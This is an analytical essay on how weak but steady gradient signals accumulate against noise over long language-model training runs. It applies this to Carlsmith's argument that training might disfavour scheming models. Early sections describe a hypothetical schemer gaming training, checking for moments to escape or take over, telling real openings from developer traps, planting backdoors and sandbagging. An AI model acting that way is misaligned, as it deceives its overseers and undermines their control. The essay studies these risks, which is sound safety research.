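# How weak but consistent gradient signals accumulate over trillions of training tokens

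## What is the claim, and why does it matter for scheming?

A weak but consistent gradient signal is a small push on a model's parameters that points in the same direction over many training steps. Random variation can be larger than the push at any one step, but it keeps changing direction and largely cancels out, while the push adds up. Over a long enough run, a very faint preference in the training objective could in principle shape the finished model. Developers now train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), so even preferences too small to see on a plot of training progress might affect the finished model.

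In *Scheming AIs*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. One of his reasons for doubt is that such a model would have to do extra reasoning, which should slightly reduce its performance. He wonders whether so small a reduction would affect training, and the answer depends partly on the statistics of training.

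### How training moves a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average loss. The unit is the nat per token with natural logarithms and the bit per token with base-2 logarithms, as *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same loss, explains. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The average loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model, so we compare two versions of a model by the gap between their average losses, written δ.

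*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, reports a training loss of 0.98 for the largest model (375 billion parameters) over the final thousand steps of pre-training. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% for the correct token. A loss gap of a millionth of a nat, our running example, changes that probability by one part in a million.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way, and the learning rate sets how far. Nobody can compute the gradient over all the text a model might see, so each step estimates it from a sample, called the minibatch. The random error in this estimate is called gradient noise. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of gradient noise measurements,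 gives the standard account, in which the minibatch gradient equals the true gradient on average and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the batch size.

They also measure the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of per-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It is roughly the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. In the language models that Aach and colleagues trained, which had up to a billion parameters, it reached about a million tokens. The largest *K2-Horizon* model used minibatches of 33.6 million tokens, so noise may be small relative to its gradient as a whole. But an inefficiency that raises the loss by a millionth of a nat contributes only a tiny part of that gradient, and in the direction of that part, the noise can still be far larger than the signal.

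Most training recipes also include weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the settings of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, each weight shrinks by about one part in 100,000 per step. The report describes this as a discount on earlier parameter values, so an update from early in training counts for less by the end.

In textbook stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each parameter changes by the learning rate times its minibatch gradient. Writers on AI safety, including Carlsmith, often say "SGD" when they mean training in general, but frontier developers use other methods. The *K2-Horizon* team trained all its models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*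 (2026), reports from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describe using Muon for most of the weights and AdamW for some or all of the others. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, then evens out its strength across directions.

The preference has a practical reason. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tuned SGD and Adam (which AdamW builds on) on a small GPT-style model, and SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. SGD can match or beat Adam at small batch sizes, but frontier runs use very large batches. A calculation for plain SGD is therefore only a first approximation to a frontier run.

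The push acts once per step, so the number of steps in a run also matters. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 45 trillion tokens at 100.6 million per step, or about 447,000 steps. DeepSeek's run used three times the data in almost the same number of steps, so the extra data made each step less noisy.

### The speed argument

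Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, is narrower than deception. It is a form of what he calls training-gaming, in which a model understands the process that trains it and deliberately aims to score well by that process. A schemer does this because it expects good scores to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. This excludes models that want high scores for their own sake and models that pursue the wrong goal without considering their training. His gut estimate was about a 25% chance that ordinary methods would produce a schemer, given a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human. He uses "reward" for any feedback signal, including next-token loss, so we can restate his argument in nats.

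Suppose two models are equally capable, but one wants to do the task and the other, a schemer, wants something else and does the task as a means to it. The schemer has to work out that it should do the task, and it could have used that computation to do the task better, so it should score slightly worse. Training favours whatever scores better, so it should disfavour schemers.

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning:

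- Deciding to game the training. The model reasons back from a long-term goal to the conclusion that it should perform well now.
- Checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. This has to happen often enough and accurately enough, and it includes telling a real opening from a trap that the developers have laid.
- Early undermining, which is optional. A model that plants backdoors in code, sabotages safety research or underperforms on purpose has to plan the sabotage and also get away with it.

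He does not think these burden a model equally. A capable model could plausibly see without much effort that good behaviour is in its interest, and it might store that conclusion instead of deriving it each time, though storing it takes up room in the parameters or some other memory. The results of checking for an opportunity are harder to store, because circumstances change. Carlsmith compares this checking to picking the moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep staging fake opportunities. A schemer may miss its chance if it checks too little, but if it checks too much it neglects the task and loses reward. Early undermining seems the most burdensome, because it requires extra thinking and also directly loses reward where it departs from what training rewards.

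Scheming may also let a model use fewer parameters. A great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so training could produce a schemer whose goal is simpler to represent than the one the developers intended. Carlsmith uses made-up figures to compare this advantage with the extra compute that scheming requires. He supposes that a network with 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, and that deciding to game the training uses at least ten of them, which contribute nothing to the model's score. That is around 0.1% of the compute. He also supposes that representing a concept such as honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The share of compute used looks a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, and his best guess is that speed outweighs simplicity.

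These are rough guesses, and he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A model might do its scheming in parallel with useful work, or remember its conclusions between inputs, and either would shrink the 0.1%. Percentages of compute and of parameters are also different quantities, and neither measures loss. The calculation doesn't convert 0.1% of serial steps into nats, and if those steps would otherwise have been idle, using them for scheming could add nothing to the loss.

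Carlsmith also considers two ways training might penalize extra reasoning. The reasoning could lower the model's score, or training could have a built-in bias towards faster computations whatever their effect on the score. Only a lower score produces a loss gap, so the case for accumulation in terms of nats depends on the first.

### "In the noise"

After making the speed argument, Carlsmith nearly retracts it. He writes that differences of 0.1% in compute or 0.0001% in parameters could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as the size of the scratchpad a developer gives the model or how early the developer stops training. His worry seems reasonable. Judging by the figures in *K2-Horizon*, the loss in the first phase of its large run ordinarily fluctuated by about a hundredth of a nat around its recent level, which is roughly ten thousand times the size of the running example.

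The worry depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far training tolerates models that score below the best they could get. He compares two firms. One fires anybody whose profits slip, so its remaining staff think about little except profit. At the other, people drink martinis at lunch, follow their own projects and need to make the firm some money some of the time. When slack is low, the fact that a model would score slightly worse is a strong reason to expect training not to produce it, but when slack is high it is hardly a reason at all. Carlsmith admits that he can't make the notion much more precise and that it may mislead. Pre-training seems to him to have less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows it, and he thinks developers might be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. On balance he would prefer less slack, because it gives more confidence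 about what kind of model training will produce.

The reply to the objection is that a steady penalty outgrows noise over a long run. The push from a loss gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only as the square root. A casino's edge is similarly hard to see in a single bet but produces a reliable profit over a year. If this carries over to real training, slack depends on the length of the run as well as the training method, and an inefficiency that survives a short run may not survive a long one. That would provide a mechanism for Carlsmith's passing remark about longer training.

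The reply does not quite meet the objection as he wrote it, because his examples of noise are not gradient noise. A developer chooses a scratchpad size for a whole run, so averaging over steps will not cancel its effect. This may do little harm to the reply, since the choice affects schemers and other models alike and may leave most of the gap between them in place. Early stopping is a bigger problem for the reply because it cuts short the gradient's push against schemers. The trillions of tokens also belong to pre-training, where Carlsmith is unsure that predicting the next token gives a model much reason to form a concept of itself. Pre-training has the least slack, but it may contain no schemers for the gradient to push against.

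### Three questions in one

"Would training remove the extra reasoning?" runs together three questions, and a yes to one of them does not carry over to the others.

Scheming may not increase the loss at all. If a schemer predicts text exactly as well as its honest counterpart, the loss gap is zero and can't push training towards the honest model, however long training lasts. Even a real gap may not be enough, because the gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes to the current parameters. If every small change towards the more efficient model raises the loss at first, gradient descent moves away from that model, however low its loss is.

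The signal-to-noise ratio measures whether a penalty's push exceeds the noise. It is the accumulated drift along a direction in parameter space divided by the typical size of the random wandering along that direction. In the simplest case, the learning rate doesn't affect the ratio, because doubling it doubles both the drift and the wandering. If the ratio is high, an observer tracking the parameters along that direction could distinguish their path from a random walk.

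Proving that the push outweighs the noise does not prove that training removes the inefficiency. The push must also move the parameters across the distance L between the version of the model with the inefficiency and the version without it. Whether it does depends on the learning rate, on L, and on anything that pulls the parameters back along the way. A push can be easy to detect and still be too slow to cover that distance during training. Noise can also carry the parameters the whole distance while the push remains undetectable, in which case chance determines which version of the model training produces.

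## Why does a steady push outgrow random noise?

Suppose the average loss has a constant slope g along one direction in parameter space. The slope measured on a minibatch of B tokens is g + ε, where ε is an error that averages to zero, so a step of plain SGD with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η(g + ε) along that direction. If the tokens are independent and the slope varies from token to token with standard deviation σ, the minibatch error has standard deviation σ/√B.

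The slope contributes ηg at every step, so after T steps the drift is ηgT. To find the diffusion, square the sum of the T errors. The result contains the square of each error and a product for every pair of errors. When the errors are independent the products average to zero, which leaves T squares with an average size of σ²/B. The sum of the errors is therefore typically about σ√(T/B), and the diffusion is ησ√(T/B). Dividing drift by diffusion gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

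ηgT ÷ ησ√(T/B) = (g/σ)√(TB) = (g/σ)√N

Here N = TB is the number of tokens in the whole run.

Like the learning rate, the batch size cancels out of the ratio of drift to diffusion. In terms of N, the drift is ηgN/B and the diffusion is ησ√N/B, so for a given amount of data, doubling the batch size halves both. Doubling the learning rate as well restores them. This is the linear scaling rule, which *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) describes as a way of preserving the scale of the gradient noise. A run with a very small η/B could still have a high ratio and hardly move, because both distances are proportional to η/B.

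To test whether the average of N measurements differs from zero, a statistician would divide the average by its standard error. This is the same quantity as the ratio of drift to diffusion. So in this idealized setting, SGD detects a faint slope exactly as well as someone who stored the slope for every token and averaged them all at the end. The drift catches up with the diffusion when N = (σ/g)², so a slope ten times fainter needs a hundred times as many tokens.

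Momentum and Adam's rescaling have little effect on how the signal grows relative to the noise. Momentum spreads each gradient over several later steps, which multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor in a long run. Adam rescales each parameter's update, which also affects both equally as long as the scale changes slowly. Muon mixes the entries of a whole weight matrix at each step, so the one-direction calculation applies to it less directly.

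### A walker with a slight lean

Suppose a walker steps right with probability 50.5% and left with probability 49.5%. The average move is a hundredth of a step to the right, and the standard deviation of a single move is almost exactly one step, so g/σ is 1/100.

| Steps taken | Drift | Typical wandering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

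After 100 steps, you can tell almost nothing about the lean from the walker's position. After 10,000 steps, about one walker in six is still to the left of the starting point. After a million steps, fewer than one in a billion billion are.

Between the first row and the last, the random wandering grows a hundredfold, but the drift overtakes it by growing ten-thousandfold. A weaker lean would need more steps to do this. If the lean were a hundred times weaker, the ratio of drift to wandering would be only 0.1 after a million steps, no better than in the first row.

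### Changing the learning rate

Developers usually raise the learning rate η at the start of a run and lower it later. When η changes from step to step, the drift is g times the sum of the learning rates, and the diffusion is σ/√B times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of drift to diffusion is then (g/σ)√B × Ση/√(Ση²).

We can express this as an effective number of steps, (Ση)²/Ση², which replaces T in the original formula. It equals T when the learning rate is constant and is smaller for every other schedule. A learning rate that falls linearly to zero gives three quarters of T, which lowers the ratio by 13%. A cosine-shaped fall to zero gives two thirds of T and lowers the ratio by 18%. Ordinary schedules therefore reduce the ratio fairly little, at least in a flat direction where nothing pulls the parameters back.

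In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to find the point at which a function reaches a target value when every measurement of the function is noisy. Their method takes smaller and smaller steps. Textbooks usually require the step sizes η to have an infinite sum (Ση) and a finite sum of squares (Ση²). The infinite sum lets the drift cover any distance, and the finite sum of squares keeps the total diffusion finite, so the noise eventually dies down.

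A learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, meets both Robbins-Monro conditions. Over 450,000 steps, the length of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the sum of 1/t is about 13.6 and the sum of 1/t² is about 1.64. The effective number of steps is therefore 112, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 63 times lower than with a constant learning rate. The first ten steps contribute about 94% of the noise variance, and the later steps are too small to average it out. The Robbins-Monro conditions guarantee that a process will settle in the right place if it runs forever, but not that it will extract a faint slope efficiently from a fixed amount of data.

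### The drift-diffusion theorem

Real networks have many parameters, and their slopes change as the parameters move. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the usual generalization, which treats SGD as a smooth flow down the gradient plus a random force whose strength is proportional to √(η/B). When the slope is constant, this model reduces to the formula above. In general, it is an approximation for small learning rates. Li, Malladi and Arora note that the formal proofs cover only unrealistically small learning rates, but in their simulations of common image-recognition set-ups, the approximation followed real SGD closely.

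Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a result about a network's outputs on test data rather than its weights. The result applies while the network's internal features are changing. They split each minibatch gradient into its average, given the training so far, and a fluctuation around that average, then follow both parts through to the test outputs.

Litman and Guo measure the length of a run by τ = ηT, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They show that the drift grows at most in proportion to τ and the diffusion at most in proportion to √(ητ/B), which equals η√(T/B). These are the same growth rates as in the one-direction calculation.

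In the same analysis, the test outputs move in proportion to τ in directions where the data contain a real pattern, but by at most order τ/√n + √(ητ/B) in directions where the data contain only noise. Here n is the number of training examples. The τ/√n term appears because a finite training set has accidental patterns, and training drifts steadily towards those too.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

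- The network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, and there is a limit to how fast the sensitivity of the test outputs can change along the path that training takes.
- The gradient noise, as it affects the test outputs, has a bounded variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/B.
- Replacing two training examples with fresh ones changes the gradients in a noise direction by an amount of order 1/n at most. Only the comparison with pure noise needs this.
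- In a signal direction, the average gradient stays at a roughly constant size.

The last assumption limits the theorem's use in the argument about scheming. "Constant size" can mean any size above zero. A slope of a hundredth of σ and a slope of a millionth of σ both qualify, but in the simple calculation the first takes 10,000 tokens to match the noise and the second takes a trillion. The theorem gives growth rates without the constants, so we need actual numbers to determine whether a particular loss gap is large enough for a particular run. Constant size is also not quite enough for linear growth, because a gradient that keeps its size but repeatedly reverses direction produces no lasting drift.

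The proof has another gap when the signal is very faint. Litman and Guo treat the effect of each step as linear and bound the resulting error by a multiple of the squared step length, to which gradient noise in every direction contributes. Over a run, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, as the drift does. For a signal of fixed size, a small enough learning rate makes the error negligible. But at a fixed learning rate, the error could exceed the drift if the signal is faint enough, and training for longer would not help.

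### What if the noise is less well behaved?

The derivation assumed that errors at different steps are independent, but it only needs each step's error to average to zero given everything that came before. The products of pairs of errors then also average to zero. Fresh minibatches in random order satisfy this condition, even though the weights at each step depend on all the earlier noise. If errors at neighbouring steps are positively correlated, the diffusion is larger by some factor, but it still grows as √T provided the correlation fades after a limited number of steps.

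Tokens from the same document are not independent. A document about chess has many tokens about chess, and they may all push a parameter the same way. Survey statisticians correct for the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and we can use their correction here. If each document has m tokens, and the slopes for two tokens from one document have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the noise rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. As an illustration, suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and the correlation is 1%. The factor is then about 11, so the run effectively has an eleventh as many tokens, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 3.3. In the worst case, where all the tokens in a document carry the same information, N should be the number of documents. The ratio still grows with the square root of the amount of data.

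Gradient noise tends to cancel when training repeats its data in epochs. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) studies this kind of training, in which every example appears once before any is repeated. If the weights stayed fixed for an epoch, the minibatch gradients would average exactly to the gradient for the whole training set, so their errors would add up to zero. An error in one direction therefore makes later errors in the opposite direction slightly more likely. With M minibatches per epoch, the correlation between any two errors is −1/(M − 1). This is tiny when M is 1,000, but the combined effect of the other 999 minibatches is enough to cancel each one's error.

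Kühn and Rosenow measured the noise late in the training of an image-recognition network, over 20 epochs of 1,000 steps, and found that it closely matched their formula. The weights fluctuate as much as the usual theory predicts in strongly curved directions, but much less in flatter ones.

Although the wandering along a flat direction no longer builds up from one epoch to the next, the errors cancel around the training set's average, which is only an estimate of the true slope. With n independent tokens in the set, this estimate is off by about σ/√n, and training follows that error as steadily as it follows the true slope. The true slope is only about (g/σ)√n times as large as the error, however many epochs a developer runs. N should therefore count distinct tokens when measuring whether training responds to a real pattern in the world.

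Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, could obscure a steady signal more. An extreme case is the family of α-stable distributions. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) explains that α = 2 is the ordinary bell curve and any lower value gives an infinite variance. A sum of N such errors typically grows as N to the power 1/α, because a few enormous errors dominate it, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as N to the power 1 − 1/α. With α = 1.5, that is the cube root of N. At a trillion tokens, the cube root is 10,000 and the square root is a million, so the ratio would be a hundred times lower than the square-root formula implies. As α approaches 1, the ratio stops growing with N.

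There is some evidence that gradient noise in language models has heavy tails. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trained a small GPT-style model on web text and found more extreme gradient errors than a bell curve would produce. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that errors during the fine-tuning of a four-billion-parameter model closely resemble samples from a fitted stable distribution. In both cases the size of the noise also changes during training, so σ is an average over the run.

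The variance may not be infinite. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that the usual way of estimating α assumes a stable distribution, and Li, Malladi and Arora prove that one such method can misclassify ordinary bell-curve noise as heavy-tailed. They also replaced SGD's noise with bell-curve noise of the same covariance and got about the same accuracy, 89%, on a standard image-recognition test. Huang and Deng consider the debate unsettled, and mention the uneven frequency of words as one possible source of heavy tails in language models.

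I think a simple argument rules out infinite variance for language models. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length has only finitely many possible inputs, so for any given weights there is a largest possible gradient and the variance is finite. The square-root law must therefore eventually apply if the weights change slowly enough, but this may take a long time. Suppose a parameter receives a gradient only from a word that appears once in a billion tokens. A run of 100 million tokens will probably never contain the word, while a run of a trillion tokens will contain it about a thousand times. Heavy tails are therefore mainly a reason to distrust the square-root law for rare patterns and short runs.

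### When the noise itself pushes

So far the noise has averaged to zero and produced only wandering. In a curved landscape it can also produce a steady push.

The loss ½h(y)x² describes a valley with a level floor and walls that get steeper towards the north. Here x is the distance from the floor's centre line, y is the position along it, and h measures the steepness of the walls. The slope along the valley is zero on the centre line, but minibatch noise keeps knocking the model off that line, to where the slope is ½h′(y)x², with h′ the rate at which the walls steepen. Because x² is positive on both sides, knocks to the left and right both push the model south, where the valley is wider, so these pushes add up even though the knocks themselves cancel.

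*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proved that something like this happens when a developer adds fresh random errors to the training labels at every step. Among the models that fit the data perfectly, training settles only on those that locally minimize a penalty on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, even though the loss doesn't include that penalty.

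In one experiment, the task was to recover a simple 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements took much longer to fall to zero, and did so only with label noise; otherwise it stayed high. In another experiment, a small network first fitted a set of points with a needlessly wiggly curve, then slowly straightened the curve when the training error was already near zero.

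Li, Wang and Arora (2021) extended the theory to more general noise and much longer runs in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* In their account of label noise, the jitter across the valley has a typical size of √η, so its square is of order η. Each step multiplies the resulting slope by η again, which gives a push of order η² per step. The model therefore needs about 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance.

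This push grows in proportion to the number of steps, as a real signal does, so it outgrows diffusion and can compete with a faint loss gap in a way that ordinary noise cannot. In the valley example, the signal contributes ηg per step and the noise contributes an amount proportional to η²/B. The ratio of the signal's contribution to the noise's is therefore proportional to gB/η. A larger batch or a lower learning rate raises this ratio, but training for longer does not change it.

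It isn't clear how much this matters for large language models. Blanc and colleagues suggested that data no model can fit perfectly might have the same effect as artificial label noise. Text is like this, since the same words can have many continuations. But Huang and Deng warn that the preference for flatter or simpler solutions depends on the model and shouldn't be treated as universal. It also depends on the optimizer. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise Adam favours a different kind of flatness from the one SGD favours. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) surveys several earlier results in which noise favours simpler networks, and work suggesting that such biases make no difference in some regimes.

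Even without curvature, noise can push a parameter in a consistent direction if the optimizer's updates aren't proportional to the gradients. Suppose a parameter's gradient is +10 in one minibatch out of ten and −1 in the other nine. The average is +0.1, so plain SGD slowly lowers the parameter. An optimizer that used only the sign of each minibatch gradient would raise it nine times out of ten. The sign-based methods that Yu and colleagues study first average gradients over recent steps, which reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. They treat Muon as a matrix version of these methods.

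The direction of these pushes is therefore hard to predict for any particular inefficiency. Noise helps the loss gap remove the inefficiency if the more efficient version of the model lies in a wider valley, but opposes the loss gap at every step if that version lies in a narrower one. In the second case, a large value of (g/σ)√N is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

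## Is a millionth of a nat enough at trillions of tokens?

The ratio (g/σ)√N depends on the slope g and the noise level σ, but an inefficiency shows up as a loss gap δ. To convert the gap into a slope, suppose a smooth path of length L leads steadily downhill from the inefficient version of a model to the efficient one. The loss falls by δ along the path, so the average slope is δ/L.

On a single token, the loss may fall by far more than δ, or it may rise. If this change has standard deviation s across tokens, the slope has a standard deviation of about s/L. Dividing the slope by its noise cancels L, so the signal-to-noise ratio after N tokens is (δ/s)√N. The ratio reaches 1 after (s/δ)² tokens.

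| Loss gap δ (nats) | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ tokens | 10⁴ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |

Using s/L for the noise assumes that each token's loss changes in roughly a straight line between the two versions. If some losses rise and then fall along the way, comparing the endpoints misses some of the noise in training, and the true ratio is lower. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption over short distances in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They moved small language models forwards and backwards along their next training update and recomputed the loss on each token. The losses mostly followed straight lines near the update, and after the early part of training, a straight-line approximation predicted the changes in loss almost perfectly. A path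 of length L could be much longer than one update, so the assumption is less safe over that distance.

Developers have disclosed enough about some recent runs to calculate the ratio for a gap of a millionth of a nat. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its default minibatch is 512 documents of 4,096 tokens each.

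| Run | Tokens | Tokens per step | Steps | Ratio if s = 1 | Ratio if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 4 trillion | 2.1 million | 1.9 million | 2.0 | 20 |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 15.1 trillion | 33.6 million | 450,000 | 3.9 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 447,000 | 6.7 | 67 |

At a ratio of 3.9, the chance that noise leaves the parameters on the wrong side of their starting point is about one in 20,000. If tokens from the same document overlap as much as in the earlier illustration, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the chance rises to about 12%. These figures assume that updates from the whole run still affect the parameters at the end. If only the most recent updates do, the calculation should use a number smaller than N.

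### How much do two models disagree about a token?

The answer depends heavily on s. Researchers do not appear to have measured s for two models that differ only by a tiny inefficiency, but they have measured the disagreement between several other kinds of related models.

Mircea and colleagues compared the loss on each token at one point in training with the loss after twice as many steps. After the early, rapid phase of learning, the average size of the change was about 0.5 nats. A standard deviation is never smaller than the average absolute deviation, so s was at least about 0.5. Around 95% of the change cancelled out because the loss rose on some tokens as it fell on others, so the overall loss fell by only about 0.025 nats. They call this pattern zero-sum learning and trace it to gradients from different tokens that point in opposing directions. They conclude that it accounts for most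 of the slowdown in learning.

Doubling the length of training changes a model a great deal, though. For smaller changes, we can estimate s from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the average loss increases when one model predicts text generated by another. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) approximates the variance of the difference in two models' losses as twice the KL divergence when both models are close to the true distribution of text.

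*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses this approximation to compare saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Late in training, versions 1,000 steps apart typically had a divergence of 0.011 bits per byte of text. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.03 nats per token, which makes s about 0.25. For models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, the divergence was 0.12 bits per byte, which makes s about 0.8. Because the paper compares losses on whole passages of about 970 bytes, these estimates already include any tendency for the tokens in a passage to vary together.

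Seeds also disagree more on some words than on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each of several model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the trained models differed more from each other than they had before training. So an inefficiency that changes a model's predictions about names and facts might have a larger s than one that changes its grammar. The larger models also came back into closer agreement late in training, which suggests that s between seeds could be smaller for a frontier model than for Pythia.

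A gap of a millionth of a nat matches the noise after 640 billion tokens if s is 0.8, and after about 60 billion if s is 0.25. Both are well within the length of the largest K2-Horizon run.

### A damaged copy of a good model

Two models trained from different seeds disagree about many things unrelated to efficiency. An inefficient model might instead be a slightly damaged copy of an efficient one, and then s could be far smaller.

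In the simplest case, the efficient version's probabilities are exactly right, and the inefficient version gives each possible next token (1 + e) times its correct probability. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the error e averages to zero. The extra loss on a token is −ln(1 + e), which is approximately −e + e²/2 when e is small. The first term averages to zero, so the average extra loss δ is about half the average of e². The variance of the extra loss, s², comes almost entirely from the first term and is about the average of e², or 2δ. The number of tokens needed, (s/δ)², is therefore about 2/δ.

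For a gap of a millionth of a nat, that is 2 million tokens, less than one minibatch in the K2-Horizon run. The spread would be 0.0014, well below the smallest value in the table above.

Real models are not exactly right, but there is evidence that this case is a fair guide to the damage from storing a trained model's weights with fewer bits, which users often do to save memory. The documentation page *Perplexity* for llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models, lists the resulting change in average loss and its standard error for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Other figures on the page imply that the test text had about 144,000 tokens, so multiplying the standard error by 380, the square root of that number, gives an estimate of s.

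| Stored precision | Loss gap δ (nats) | Estimated s | (s/δ)² | 2/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 21,000 | 4,700 |
| 6-bit | 0.0035 | 0.11 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 4-bit | 0.028 | 0.27 | 92 | 72 |
| 2-bit | 0.45 | 1.1 | 6 | 4.5 |

For the 2-bit, 4-bit and 6-bit copies, the formula 2/δ comes within a factor of two of the estimate from the measured spread. It does worse for the 8-bit copy, partly because llama.cpp saves space by rounding the original model's outputs that it stores for comparison. Comparing the original with its own rounded outputs gives a spread of about 0.05. If this rounding and the 8-bit storage affect the losses independently, their variances add, so the rounding accounts for a little over half of the 8-bit copy's variance. Without it, the copy's spread would be about 0.04 instead of 0.06.

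These results do not hold for every way of storing a model. Kishino and colleagues also compared models with their 8-bit copies, using different models and a different rounding method, and found a typical divergence of 0.44 bits per byte. This implies a spread of about 1.6 nats, some 25 times the llama.cpp figure. The two groups estimated the spread differently, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat any one value of s as typical.

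The spread s can be large even when the loss gap δ is small. A change to an imperfect model can correct some of its errors while introducing others. The corrections and new errors both increase s, but they have opposite effects on δ. Two models trained from different random seeds can therefore differ by 0.8 nats on a typical token and still have nearly the same average loss. Removing an inefficiency could similarly improve some predictions and worsen others if it takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use for many different predictions.

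The spread is also small if the inefficiency raises the loss on only a few tokens. If it adds one nat to the loss on one token in a million, the average increase is a millionth of a nat per token and the spread is a thousandth. The total increase matches the noise after about a million tokens, which is the amount of text in which an affected token appears about once.

For a loss gap of a millionth of a nat, the number of tokens needed could plausibly range from a few million to several hundred billion. If a downhill path exists and the whole run counts, the push would exceed the noise in a current frontier run throughout this range. With s = 0.8, the push from a loss gap as small as 0.2 millionths of a nat could match the noise in the largest K2-Horizon run.

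### Why not use the gradient noise scale?

Developers already measure the noise in their gradients, and it would be convenient if these measurements gave σ directly. The usual measure is the gradient noise scale, the ratio of the gradient's total variance to its squared length. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced it to predict the largest minibatch worth using.

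They calculated how much of the benefit of the best possible step in the direction of the true gradient survives when a minibatch supplies only an estimate. The surviving fraction is 1/(1 + 𝓑/B), where B is the batch size and 𝓑 is the noise scale. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than 𝓑, but adds almost nothing when B is much larger. At B = 𝓑, a step makes half the progress it would without noise.

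In its full form, 𝓑 gives more weight to directions where the loss curves sharply. The version most people measure drops these weights, which is valid only if the curvature is the same in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic, but in their experiments the two versions usually differed by only a small factor. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude on tasks ranging from image recognition to the video game *Dota 2*.

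The OpenGNS dataset of Aach and colleagues covers 433 training runs, 178 of them with GPT-style language models. In the well-tuned language-model runs, the noise scale ended between 500,000 and a million tokens. It depended mainly on the loss, and models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. Changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16, with the same model and batch size, also changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

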